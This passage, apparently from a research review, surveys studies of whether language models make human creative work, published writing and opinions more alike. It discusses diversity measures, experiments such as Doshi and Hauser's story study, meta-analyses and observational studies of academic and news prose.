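| Models in the trend | 27, up to August 2025 | 68, up to July 2026 | 58, up to autumn 2026 |
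| Comparison | within one model | between developers | one model against all others |
| Measure | Hill number of order 1 | cosine distance | surprisal |

The most important difference is that Wright and colleagues measured diversity within each model, while Patel and colleagues compared models with each other and found that they had become more alike. Each model can offer more variety even as the models grow more alike. Suppose two models each draw equally from ten claims about the Berlin Wall, with two claims in common, and their successors both draw equally from the same twenty claims. Within-model diversity doubles from 10 to 20, but the chance that a claim from one model matches a claim from the other also rises, from 2% to 5%. Pooled diversity rises slightly, from 17.4 to 20.

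The results also depend on the measure. When Wright and colleagues applied mean pairwise cosine to the answers in their own study, most of the rise in diversity over time disappeared, as did the effects of retrieval and model size. Only Gemma 1 and GPT-5 stood out, though search was still more diverse than the models. Embeddings of whole essays mostly reflect the topic and general approach, so they can change little when individual facts change. This can't fully explain the disagreement with Patel and colleagues, who used the same encoder and found a decline where Wright and colleagues found little change.

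Model release dates may explain some of the remaining difference. On the open-ended requests, Patel and colleagues found the clearest decline among models released from 2025 onward, and Wright and colleagues tested few of those models.

One-word answers can't include the extra detail that raises claim diversity. A newer model could give many more facts about trees in longer answers and still answer "oak" when limited to one word. Parikh's score also depends on other models' answers, so it can fall even if a model's own answers stay just as varied.

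Researchers could test this directly by giving each model the same prompts many times, splitting the answers into claims, and calculating within-model, between-model and pooled diversity for each generation of models. Much of the data already exists for models up to GPT-5, because Wright and colleagues have published the claims they extracted.

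## Better individual work, less varied collective work

A model can give many people nearly the same suggestion without making their work more alike, because they may ignore or rework it. Researchers test the effect of suggestions by randomly assigning some people an assistant. In most of these experiments, people with an assistant produced less varied work as a group, and in several, the average quality of their work was higher.

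### Why users don't notice

Suppose ten people each list ten ideas for a birthday present, and no idea appears on two lists. Together they have 100 ideas. Then they all consult the same assistant. Each person still lists ten different ideas, but the lists now contain only 20 distinct ideas in total, each on five lists. Within-person diversity is still 10, between-person diversity has fallen from 10 to 2, and pooled diversity has fallen from 100 to 20. Each person sees only their own list, which is as varied as before and may contain better ideas.

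*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) found this pattern among 36 people who brainstormed with either ChatGPT or Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice for artists who are stuck. One person's ideas were about equally similar to one another with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. The study compared two tools, so it doesn't show that people have less varied ideas with ChatGPT than on their own. A shuffled deck gives different people different cards, which might have made their ideas more varied than usual.

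### Eight-sentence stories

The best-known experiment is reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). Doshi and Hauser paid 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned 95 people to write without AI, 100 to a group that could request one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and 98 to a group that could request up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary that writers could read but not copy and paste. Of the writers who could request ideas, 88% requested at least one.

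Another 600 people each rated six of the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing that some writers had received ideas from AI.

| Change compared with stories written without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

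The improvement depended on how participants had scored on the Divergent Association Task, the test of listing unrelated words, which they took before writing. High scorers wrote equally good stories with and without AI. With AI, low scorers' stories improved by up to 10.7% in novelty and 11.5% in usefulness, which brought them level with the high scorers' stories.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity as the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The increase of 0.87 points on a scale of 0 to 100 is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories written without AI. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that the writers stayed close to the plots they had read.

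Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ between the groups. The writers did not notice even the improvement that other readers could see.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but writers collectively produce a narrower range of stories. Whether this dilemma would last depends on what readers are used to. The raters presumably judged novelty against stories they already knew, few of them written with AI. If writing with AI became normal, readers would start to recognize the plots, and writers would have a reason to avoid them. The gain in usefulness would probably last longer, since a story can suit teenagers even if many similar ones exist.

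### How a correction reversed the result

Liu and Shu, who traced the supposed change in conservative speech on Reddit to text length, tested their methods on the same 293 stories. On Doshi and Hauser's original measure, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the others by 0.56 standard deviations (calculated from stories written without AI). With three other encoders, the effect was between 0.29 and 0.50. It appeared even with DeBERTa, the encoder that produced the error on Reddit. The AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer, and controlling for length under DeBERTa reduced the effect to 0.21, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

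Liu and Shu then centered the embeddings by subtracting their average, and rescaled them to equal length. The effect changed sign under all three encoders, to between −0.23 and −0.39, so the stories written without AI now seemed more alike.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two thirds of the stories came from the groups with access to AI, so the overall average is closer to those stories than to the rest. Suppose that, measured from this average, all the stories written without AI share a component of length 2 in one direction, and all the AI-assisted stories share a component of length 1 in the opposite direction. Each story also has its own component, at right angles to every other component, with length 4 for stories written without AI and 3 for AI-assisted ones. Two AI-assisted stories are then 4.2 apart, which makes them more alike than two stories written without AI,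 which are 5.7 apart.

Scaling the remainders to equal length removes this difference in spread. The cosine between two stories written without AI becomes 2²/(2² + 4²), or 0.20, while the cosine between two AI-assisted stories becomes 1²/(1² + 3²), or 0.10. The stories written without AI look twice as similar because they all lie on the same side of the average and further from it than the AI-assisted stories do.

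Liu and Shu recommend measuring the squared distance from each story to the average of the other stories in its group, without stretching. Centering doesn't change this distance because it moves all the stories by the same amount. On this measure, the effect was again between 0.29 and 0.52 standard deviations in the original direction. The reversal was therefore an artifact of the correction, and Doshi and Hauser's finding holds.

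### The model's words and the writer's

People who write with a model might produce more similar text because they insert its suggestions or because reading them changes what they write themselves. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, could separate these two effects because their software recorded every keystroke. They hired 38 experienced writers and copyeditors, who wrote 300 argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When using a model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them.

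The writers used both models about equally. They asked for suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepted about 70% of the time, and the models wrote roughly a third of the text. Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then compared the wording of these lists.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between the key points of two essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
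| Share of key points that are distinct, when similar ones count as the same | 54% | 51% | 49% |
| Share of five-word phrases that are distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those in the other two groups. They often repeated phrases that echoed the assignment, and "keep up with the news" appeared 14 times in them and 6 times in the essays people wrote alone.

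The words people typed themselves were no more repetitive when they had help. The key points they contributed were about equally similar with either model, but the key points InstructGPT contributed were more alike than GPT-3's. Most of the loss of diversity therefore came from inserted model text. Doshi and Hauser's writers couldn't paste anything, yet their stories still became more alike, so people can also adopt a model's ideas and express them in their own words.

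The difference between the two models matters to developers because it suggests that post-training causes the loss. The evidence that the base model is harmless is weaker. GPT-3 falls between InstructGPT and writing alone in every row of the table, and an experiment with 100 essays per group could easily miss a small effect. The test that compared average overlap also probably overstates the certainty of the results, because it treated the essays as independent even though each person wrote about eight of them.

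### When the assistant is taken away

If people absorb a model's habits, their work might stay more uniform after they stop using it. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked 460 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. In the first three rounds, one group worked alone, another saw seven ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each object, and a third saw seven strategies instead. GPT-4o based these on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with steps such as "substitute" and "combine". Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute, to make them forget what they had seen, and did a final round alone with a new object.

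While the help was available, ideas varied about as much from person to person in all three groups. Kumar and colleagues had expected people who saw the same ideas to converge, but participants seem to have preferred their own ideas, even though GPT-4o's scored almost half a point higher for originality on a five-point scale.

In the final round, people who had previously seen strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had always worked alone. Seeing lists of ideas had no such lasting effect. This suggests that learning a shared method of thinking can narrow a group's ideas for longer than seeing shared examples.

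The experiment can't separate the effect of AI from that of the SCAMPER checklist, because nobody received the checklist from a teacher or a leaflet. Any course that teaches everyone the same method might have the same effect. The one-minute delay is also too short to show much about what remains after a week.

### Experiments in which variety rose

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2025) provides the most direct counterevidence. More than 800 people from over 40 countries read example ideas and then contributed one of their own. The examples came from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the participants' ideas became more varied as a group, and their variety also changed faster. A small number of AI examples had no such effect. The ideas were no more creative on average, and telling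 people which examples came from AI made no overall difference.

This result is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's because the two experiments had different baselines. Doshi and Hauser's comparison group had no examples to read, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparison group read other people's ideas. People who read one another's ideas may keep repeating them, and ChatGPT can add ideas from outside the group. An assistant could therefore make a group's work less varied than if its members worked alone, but more varied than if they copied one another. The right baseline depends on what people would do without the assistant. A novelist might work without examples, while somebody planning a wedding would probably look at photographs of other weddings.

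How an assistant helps may matter as much as whether people use one. In the experiments in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after they talked to an assistant that asked them questions. An assistant that made suggestions narrowed the range of creative uses for objects but not the range of ideas for new products. Questions can draw on people's existing knowledge, which differs from person to person. Kumar and colleagues' strategies were also meant to make people think for themselves, but gave everyone much the same method.

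In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) took 1,375 existing student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College, all written without AI, and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini revise each essay with three different prompts. One prompt asked only for improvements, another asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and the third let the model rewrite the essay in its own way. A larger model, GPT-5, then scored all the essays for quality and for five structural features. Average quality rose from 2.7 on a six-point scale to between 4.2 and 4.7.

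| Change in the variance of scores | "Improve" | Stronger argument | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The cohesion scores show how an assistant can remove differences between writers. Inoshita and colleagues divided the essays into thirds by their original cohesion, with averages of 2.1, 2.9 and 3.5 out of 5. After the simple request for improvement, all three averages were about 4.1. Variety fell because the essays that started furthest from this level changed most; an equal increase for every essay would have preserved the differences. Few teachers would regret this loss of variety, because the essays had differed mostly in how well they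 held together.

The increases in the table are weaker evidence of greater variety, because the scores measure an argument's depth and not its content. If GPT-5-mini added the same counterargument to some essays and none to others, the scores would vary more even though the essays' content became more alike. The experiment shows that one model can raise or lower the variance of the same feature, depending on the prompt. Students might use different prompts, reject some changes or edit the result, so the findings may not carry over to their own use of the model.

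### The average effect

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They used a three-level model to account for effect sizes that came from the same study. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations, which De Rooij and Biskjaer call small. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more similar to the rest of its group than about 63% of unassisted pieces are to theirs. The effect held up in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results) did not explain it.

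The effect was stronger when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they did open-ended exercises, such as finding uses for a paperclip. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, de Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at writing and visual art but found no strong evidence that these differed from the open-ended exercises. A defined problem has fewer good answers, so people may rely more on what the model suggests. *Partnering with Generative AI* found the opposite pattern. Suggestions reduced variety in the open-ended task but not in the product ideas, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

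De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect persists after people stop using AI and that it occurs outside the laboratory. Both findings are based on small subsets of the studies.

An earlier meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations. Part of the gap may come from how the underlying studies measured diversity. Using the same stories and encoders, Liu and Shu found an effect of 0.29–0.50 when they compared each story with the average of the others, and 0.58–1.03 when they used mean pairwise cosine. An average across studies with different measures is therefore good evidence that diversity falls, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much.

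The size of the individual benefit is also uncertain. Holzner and colleagues estimate that people with AI do 0.27 standard deviations better on creative tasks than people without it. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, which covers 44 studies, gives 0.54 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.81). It also reports larger gains for non-experts and a possible bias towards publishing positive results. These figures can't show whether the benefit outweighs the loss of variety, because there is no common scale for valuing a standard deviation of quality against a standard deviation of similarity.

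### From short tasks to ordinary use

In most of these experiments, everyone with AI used the same model, so the results describe a society in which everybody uses one assistant. If half of all writers used it, a quarter of the pairs of writers would consist of two users. Mean pairwise similarity would then rise by a quarter of the full effect, assuming that a user and a non-user are no more alike than two non-users. If the users split evenly between two assistants, the rise would be between an eighth and a quarter of the full effect, depending on how much the assistants' suggestions overlap. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) studies such partial adoption and finds that variety declines as more people use the same assistant, while more varied assistants and closer interaction between person and assistant help preserve it.

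The experiments also used much more uniform requests than ordinary users make. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone who requested an idea about the open seas sent GPT-4 the same sentence, and nobody could reply to ask for something different. Somebody writing at home might mention their grandfather's fishing boat, giving the model a detail to build on that no other user had supplied. Doshi and Hauser expect free interaction to make AI more helpful, but it could either increase or reduce variety. Stories may differ more when people can add their own material, but people who can ask for a finished story may also contribute less than the participants did.

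The second possibility is becoming more important as models do more of the work. In these experiments, people mostly wrote while a model made suggestions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) starts from the reverse arrangement, in which a chain of AI systems does most of the writing and a person contributes at one stage. Results from GPT-3 and GPT-4 may not apply to that arrangement.

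Tasks that take minutes also give people no time to adapt. A novelist who uses an assistant for a year might learn to recognize and avoid the plots it suggests most often, or might stop looking for others. Doshi and Hauser's participants were ordinary people with no stake in whether their stories stood out, while a professional writer's income may depend on it.

Finally, the experiments compare roughly equal numbers of works written with and without AI, so they can't measure the variety added by people who would have written nothing without help. Publishers and readers also choose which works to publish and read, and they may favour either the familiar or the unusual. The combined effect can be observed only in published writing.

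## Whether published writing has become more alike since ChatGPT

Studies of published writing describe three changes since the release of ChatGPT, which headlines often conflate. Words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "crucial", have become more common. Average style has shifted, for instance towards longer words. Different writers' work may also have become more alike, which is the only one of the three changes that is homogenization.

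Suppose five columnists start using the same assistant between 2021 and 2024, and it pushes each of them equally far.

| Columnist | "Crucial" per 10,000 words, 2021 | 2024 | Words per sentence, 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 26 | 29 |
| Carl | 4 | 7 | 18 | 21 |
| Dina | 6 | 9 | 22 | 25 |
| Eva | 8 | 11 | 20 | 23 |

We can't tell from averages alone whether writers have converged. Among the five columnists, the average use of "crucial" has risen from 4 to 7 and the average sentence has grown from 20 words to 23, but any two columnists differ by exactly as much as they did before. If all five had instead arrived at 7 uses and 23 words, the averages would be the same, but the columnists would no longer differ on either measure.

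A new word can make writers differ more for a while. If none of a hundred writers uses "delve" and then fifty start using it, the group has become more varied in this respect. It becomes uniform again only if nearly everyone adopts the word.

A large study found that the average complexity of texts rose, while texts came to differ less in complexity. Scimex's press summary of the study, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), instead says that heavier use of language models "continued to reduce the complexity of language over time".

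### Rewriting the same texts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. Three of the datasets, with about 778,000 texts, were for tracking changes over time. The most quoted figure, a fall of 21–50% in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a much smaller controlled experiment in which models rewrote texts by people. Sourati also led the opinion paper that makes the fullest case for concern.

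Sourati and colleagues gave each text a complexity score that averages five features. Four concern vocabulary: the probability that two randomly chosen words are the same, the Shannon entropy of the words, the share of words that are distinct, and the number that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. The variance of the scores measures how much texts differ in complexity. This is only one aspect of style, since two texts can have equal scores and share almost no words.

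The experiment used 1,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for fiction, and 1,000 computer science abstracts from arXiv, all from before ChatGPT. Three models each rewrote every text twice, once when asked to rephrase it and once when asked to use the best syntax and grammar.

| Change in variance after rewriting | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
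| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

Ten of the twelve changes are statistically significant falls. The other two are a 16% fall, which is not significant, and a 23% rise with Llama 3. The rise narrowly misses significance on one test, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the variances excludes "no change", so Llama 3 may have made the abstracts more varied. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 for clarity, concision, a more formal tone and so on, and the variance fell with those requests too.

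The design rules out most other explanations because the authors, topics and dates are the same before and after. However, Sourati and colleagues did not adjust for text length, which affects the share of distinct words. If a model brings texts closer to a common length, their scores will converge for that reason alone.

The experiment also shows what happens when a model rewrites *everything*, and the effect of partial use can have the opposite sign. Let w be the share of texts that a model rewrites, and d the distance between the average scores of rewritten and untouched texts. The variance of all the texts together is then

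(1 − w) × variance of untouched texts + w × variance of rewritten texts + w(1 − w)d²

If a model rewrites a third of the texts and lowers their variance from 1 to 0.7, the variance of all the texts together is 0.9 + 0.22d², where d is how far rewriting shifts the average, in standard deviations of the original texts. When d is more than about two thirds, the texts as a whole become more varied, because there are now two distinct styles. A fall of 21–50% when every text is rewritten therefore doesn't predict what happens when only some people use assistants.

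### Guessing who wrote a text

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether a program can still infer an author's traits after a text is edited. They trained programs on writing by people with known traits, such as student essays with personality scores and speeches from the US Congress, then tested them on rewritten versions. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.05 to 0.09 for each of six kinds of trait. It fell from 0.66 to 0.59 for political party, where guessing scores 0.49, and from 0.35 to 0.26 for age group, where guessing scores 0.24.

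This result also comes from controlled rewriting, and it is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. The programs were trained only on unedited texts, and their errors on the rewritten ones were skewed. They misclassified Republicans as Democrats far more often than the reverse, and they overestimated authors' ages. A uniform shift of all speeches towards a Democratic style would cause the party errors without making the speeches more alike. Training new programs on the rewritten texts would show how much information about the authors was lost. Psychologists who rely on the old cues have reason to worry even if little was lost.

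### The same measure over time

For the observational part of their study, Sourati and colleagues calculated the monthly variance in writing complexity from January 2018 for 318,490 stories from r/WritingPrompts, 80,238 abstracts in computational linguistics and computer vision, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States. The Patch data end in November 2023 and the other data in November 2024. They fitted a line to each series and allowed its level and slope to change at ChatGPT's release.

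All three lines bend downwards after the release, which is evidence that these texts came to differ less in complexity. The abstracts had already been converging since 2018, and the rate of convergence nearly tripled. Only Patch shows an immediate drop, although the researchers write in their general discussion as if one were typical. Few local reporters could have changed how they wrote within weeks of the release, so a change in Patch's contributors or editing may explain the drop better than ChatGPT does.

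To connect the decline to AI, the researchers estimated the share of AI-written texts each month with Binoculars, a program that flags unusually predictable wording. They then used a Granger test to check whether past AI use improved a forecast of the variance based on its own history. It improved the forecast for the stories and the abstracts, but not for Patch. For the stories, the test fits 41 coefficients to 62 months of data, which makes a chance result more likely. A Granger test can also give a positive result because some other trend drives both series.

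After 2022, many computational linguists turned to studying language models, which could by itself have made their abstracts more alike. The analysis does not adjust for topic or text length, and it does not track individual authors over time.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed all 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Authors submit papers in September for the following spring's conference, so the 2024 papers were the first for which they could have used ChatGPT widely.

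| Median paper | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTLD, first 1,500 words (higher = more varied vocabulary) | 91.4 | 108.6 |
| Yule's K, first 1,500 words (higher = more repetitive vocabulary) | 95.9 | 83.7 |
| Variation in sentence length | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Letters per word | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Flesch reading ease (lower = harder) | 29.4 | 22.3 |

MTLD rose by 18.9% and Yule's K fell by 12.7%, so vocabulary became more varied by both measures. Sentence rhythm did not change. Kosch and colleagues conclude that the prose did not homogenize, and that this contradicts the findings of Sourati and colleagues.

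But all these measures describe variety *within* a paper, and papers with varied vocabularies can still resemble one another. Sourati and colleagues found a similar rise within texts, as the average of their complexity features went up, but the variance between texts went down. Some researchers treat a higher MTLD as a sign of AI use. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), the strictest test for whether an author writes with AI requires a rise in both AI-typical words and MTLD.

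Kosch and colleagues measured shared phrasing as the percentage of distinct four-word phrases that occur in at least two papers in a sample. For each year, they averaged this percentage over 60 samples of 25 papers, using only the first 2,000 words of each paper. It was about 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025 (about a tenth higher), and 0.39% again in 2026.

This pattern doesn't fit an effect of ChatGPT, since the 2021 papers were submitted two years before its release and the increase vanished in the year when AI use was probably highest. The measure is also crude, because it counts a phrase shared by two papers as much as a phrase found in all 25. Stray text can easily distort it too. An earlier version of the analysis showed shared phrasing falling in recent years, until the researchers noticed that the most common phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's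 copyright notice, which their software had extracted along with the text of 20 of the 25 papers.

A direct comparison with the results of Sourati and colleagues would require the variance in MTLD across papers for each year. Kosch and colleagues have already computed MTLD for every paper, so calculating the variance would take little extra work.

### Traces of a native language

If assistants make academic English more uniform, it should become harder to tell a Japanese author from a German one. Utami and Sasano (2026) tested this in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* by training two models to guess an author's native language from an abstract. They ran the models on 1,200 computational linguistics papers, 50 for each of eight language groups in each of three periods. The better model was right for 73% of papers up to 2015 and 63% of papers from 2023 to 2025. Random guessing would be right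 12.5% of the time.

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. The drop between the earliest papers and those of 2016–2022 is statistically significant, but the further drop after 2022 is not. Utami and Sasano suggest that machine translation, which improved greatly in 2016, started the convergence. But with 400 papers per period, their test would miss a real fall of five percentage points about two-thirds of the time, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect of language models.

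Their more detailed counts show that differences between groups narrowed, which MTLD could not reveal. Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors used to write "the" and "a" less often than Europeans, because their own languages have no articles. In the latest period, the Europeans' use fell sharply towards the East Asian level. When Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the abstracts, native language became harder to guess than in the real abstracts from any period. This result is an upper limit on the effect, for the same reason as in the other rewriting experiment.

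### Favoured words in the news and on the web

The evidence that AI-favoured words have spread is much stronger. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025), a student workshop paper from a major computational linguistics conference, compared about 33,000 English news articles from 2018 with 29,000 from 2024. Words typical of AI rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text. When the researchers split each year's articles in half to measure chance variation, the halves differed by only 0.016 percentage points.

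Fitterer and colleagues found no loss of lexical diversity. MTLD rose from 214 to 255, while two other measures barely changed. The researchers suspect that assistants replace repeated words with synonyms, which would raise MTLD in particular. All three again measure diversity within single articles, and the researchers doubt that these measures can detect a loss of variety across a large collection.

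*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) extends the search beyond English. Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini write the second half of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language, then compared its wording with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the journalists' originals. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages, so its overuse of certain words carries over from one language to another.

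Juzek then checked how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, with an average rise of 15.1%. The largest increases were in Romanian (89%) and German (71%). Words that the model and the journalists used equally often declined by 4.5% on average, so a general change in the news collections probably doesn't explain the rise. A model trained on recent news could also have picked up words that were already becoming more common, but Juzek got similar results with other versions of GPT.

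If the same ideas become more common in news across dozens of languages, news in those languages has become more alike in that respect. But this collection can't show whether journalists within a language have converged, because its sentences are shuffled and there is no record of who wrote them. A few outlets that publish mostly AI text could produce the same averages as a slight change in everyone's style.

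For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 490,000 English web pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest sample, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. The rate was about 9% on .com sites in early 2026, compared with 1% on .edu and .gov sites. The program also flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the increase on those sites.

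On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026, and a set of AI-typical words more than doubled in frequency. These averages would rise if AI-written pages were added to the web, even if people wrote just as before. Bestvater and colleagues did not measure whether pages have become more alike. If AI writes a third of new pages and people write the rest, the web could easily resemble the example above, where a second style temporarily adds variety. The sample also leaves out much of what people read because sites with paywalls or logins are rare in the archive, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

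### What it takes to attribute a change to language models

A change after November 2022 could have many causes, from a new editor to a war. To attribute it to language models, researchers need a comparison group that shows what would have happened anyway. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) uses native English speakers, on the assumption that they have less to gain from AI. In the journal *PLOS ONE*, papers by native speakers became 5.3% longer between 2022 and 2025, while papers by other authors became 8.9% longer. The gap shrank from about 730 words to 442. A trend that affected everyone equally can't explain this convergence between the two groups. But native speakers also use AI assistants, so the comparison may understate the effect. Without data on who used AI, the link remains an inference.

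Adoption is difficult to measure. Marker words go out of date quickly. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, presumably because newer models use it less or authors delete it, while "underscore" kept rising. Detection programs miss texts that a model only polished. Researchers who infer AI use from a text's wording and then study that same wording also risk circular reasoning. Records of actual use, such as logs from a writing tool, would avoid this, but none of these studies of published writing had them.

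Comparisons also have to hold topic constant, because topic affects even marker words. "Tapestry", a supposed sign of AI, peaked at CHI in 1995, when researchers were studying a system of that name. Kosch and colleagues therefore looked only at words such as "of", "this" and "while", which carry no subject matter. Given one paper from before 2024 and one from after, a program using only these words picks the later one 86% of the time. With the dividing line at 2014, when nothing comparable happened, it is right 58% of the time. Average style has therefore changed in a way that new research topics can't explain.

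The people writing also change over time. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the recent authors must be new. Online communities can turn over even faster. In r/AskConservatives, one of the forums where text length misled researchers about homogenization, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of all later comments, according to Liu. Following the same people over time separates changes in how they write from changes in who is writing. Liu did this by measuring how close each author's comments were to everyone else's in the same month, adjusting for length and for how much the author wrote. Among authors active both before and after ChatGPT's release, the comments did not become significantly more alike.

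| Study | Comparison | Measure of AI use | Same topics | Same authors | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues, rewriting | original texts | assigned by researchers | yes | yes | no |
| Sourati and colleagues, over time | none | detection program | no | no | no |
| Kosch and colleagues | earlier periods | marker words | partly | no | yes |
| Utami and Sasano | earlier periods | none | one field | no | partly |
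| Fitterer and colleagues | random halves of each year | marker words | no | no | partly |
| Juzek | words the model doesn't overuse | marker words | no | no | yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | pages from before ChatGPT | detection program | no | no | yes, for word counts |

Only the rewriting experiment comes close to meeting the requirements, and its texts were never published. Among the observational studies, Juzek makes the strongest case for attributing a change to language models, but that change is in word frequencies. The evidence for a cause is weaker in the studies that compare writers or groups of writers.

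Convergence in published writing is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT because some of it began earlier. The abstracts that Sourati and colleagues studied were converging from 2018, traces of writers' native languages were fading from academic English well before 2022, and CHI papers began to share more phrases in 2021. Comparing one date before ChatGPT with one after would attribute all of this change to language models. They may still have sped it up, as the faster convergence of the abstracts suggests. But an acceleration is harder to attribute than a sudden start, because researchers have to know how the older trend would have continued without language models.

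## Narrowed opinions and shifted cultural norms

Assistants may also change what people believe and what they consider good manners. As with writing style, these changes count as homogenization only if people become more alike (a narrowing), but most experiments on opinions and cultural norms measure shifts in the average.

Suppose five people rate the statement "Employees should never contradict their boss" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

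| | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift without narrowing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Narrowing without shift | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 0.4 |

The narrowing leaves the average at 4 but removes nine tenths of the variance.

Researchers can mistake a shift in opinion for a narrowing because the response scale stops at 7. If people who answered 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 all become more convinced by the equivalent of two points, they now answer 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and the variance falls from 2 to 0.64.

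Variance and Hill numbers can also move in opposite directions. If a population that was evenly spread over all seven ratings splits into equal camps at 1 and 7, the effective number of opinions falls from 7 to 2, but the variance rises from 4 to 9. The effective number is better suited to measuring the loss of opinions, and the variance to measuring polarization.

### Whose norms are gaining

A diversity index doesn't show which culture is gaining. Suppose half of a company's staff write direct emails and half write indirect ones, so the effective number of styles is 2. The effective number at order 2 falls to 1.22 whether 90% end up writing directly or 90% end up writing indirectly, because Hill numbers depend only on the sizes of the shares, not on which style holds each one. Rios-Sialer therefore wants researchers to ask which norm a model's outputs converge on, as well as how strongly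 it attracts them.

Measuring direction requires a reference point for each culture, such as the average embedding of texts that its members wrote without help. Call these averages I for Indians and A for Americans. The position of any other text x on the line between them is

position = (x − I) · (A − I) / |A − I|²

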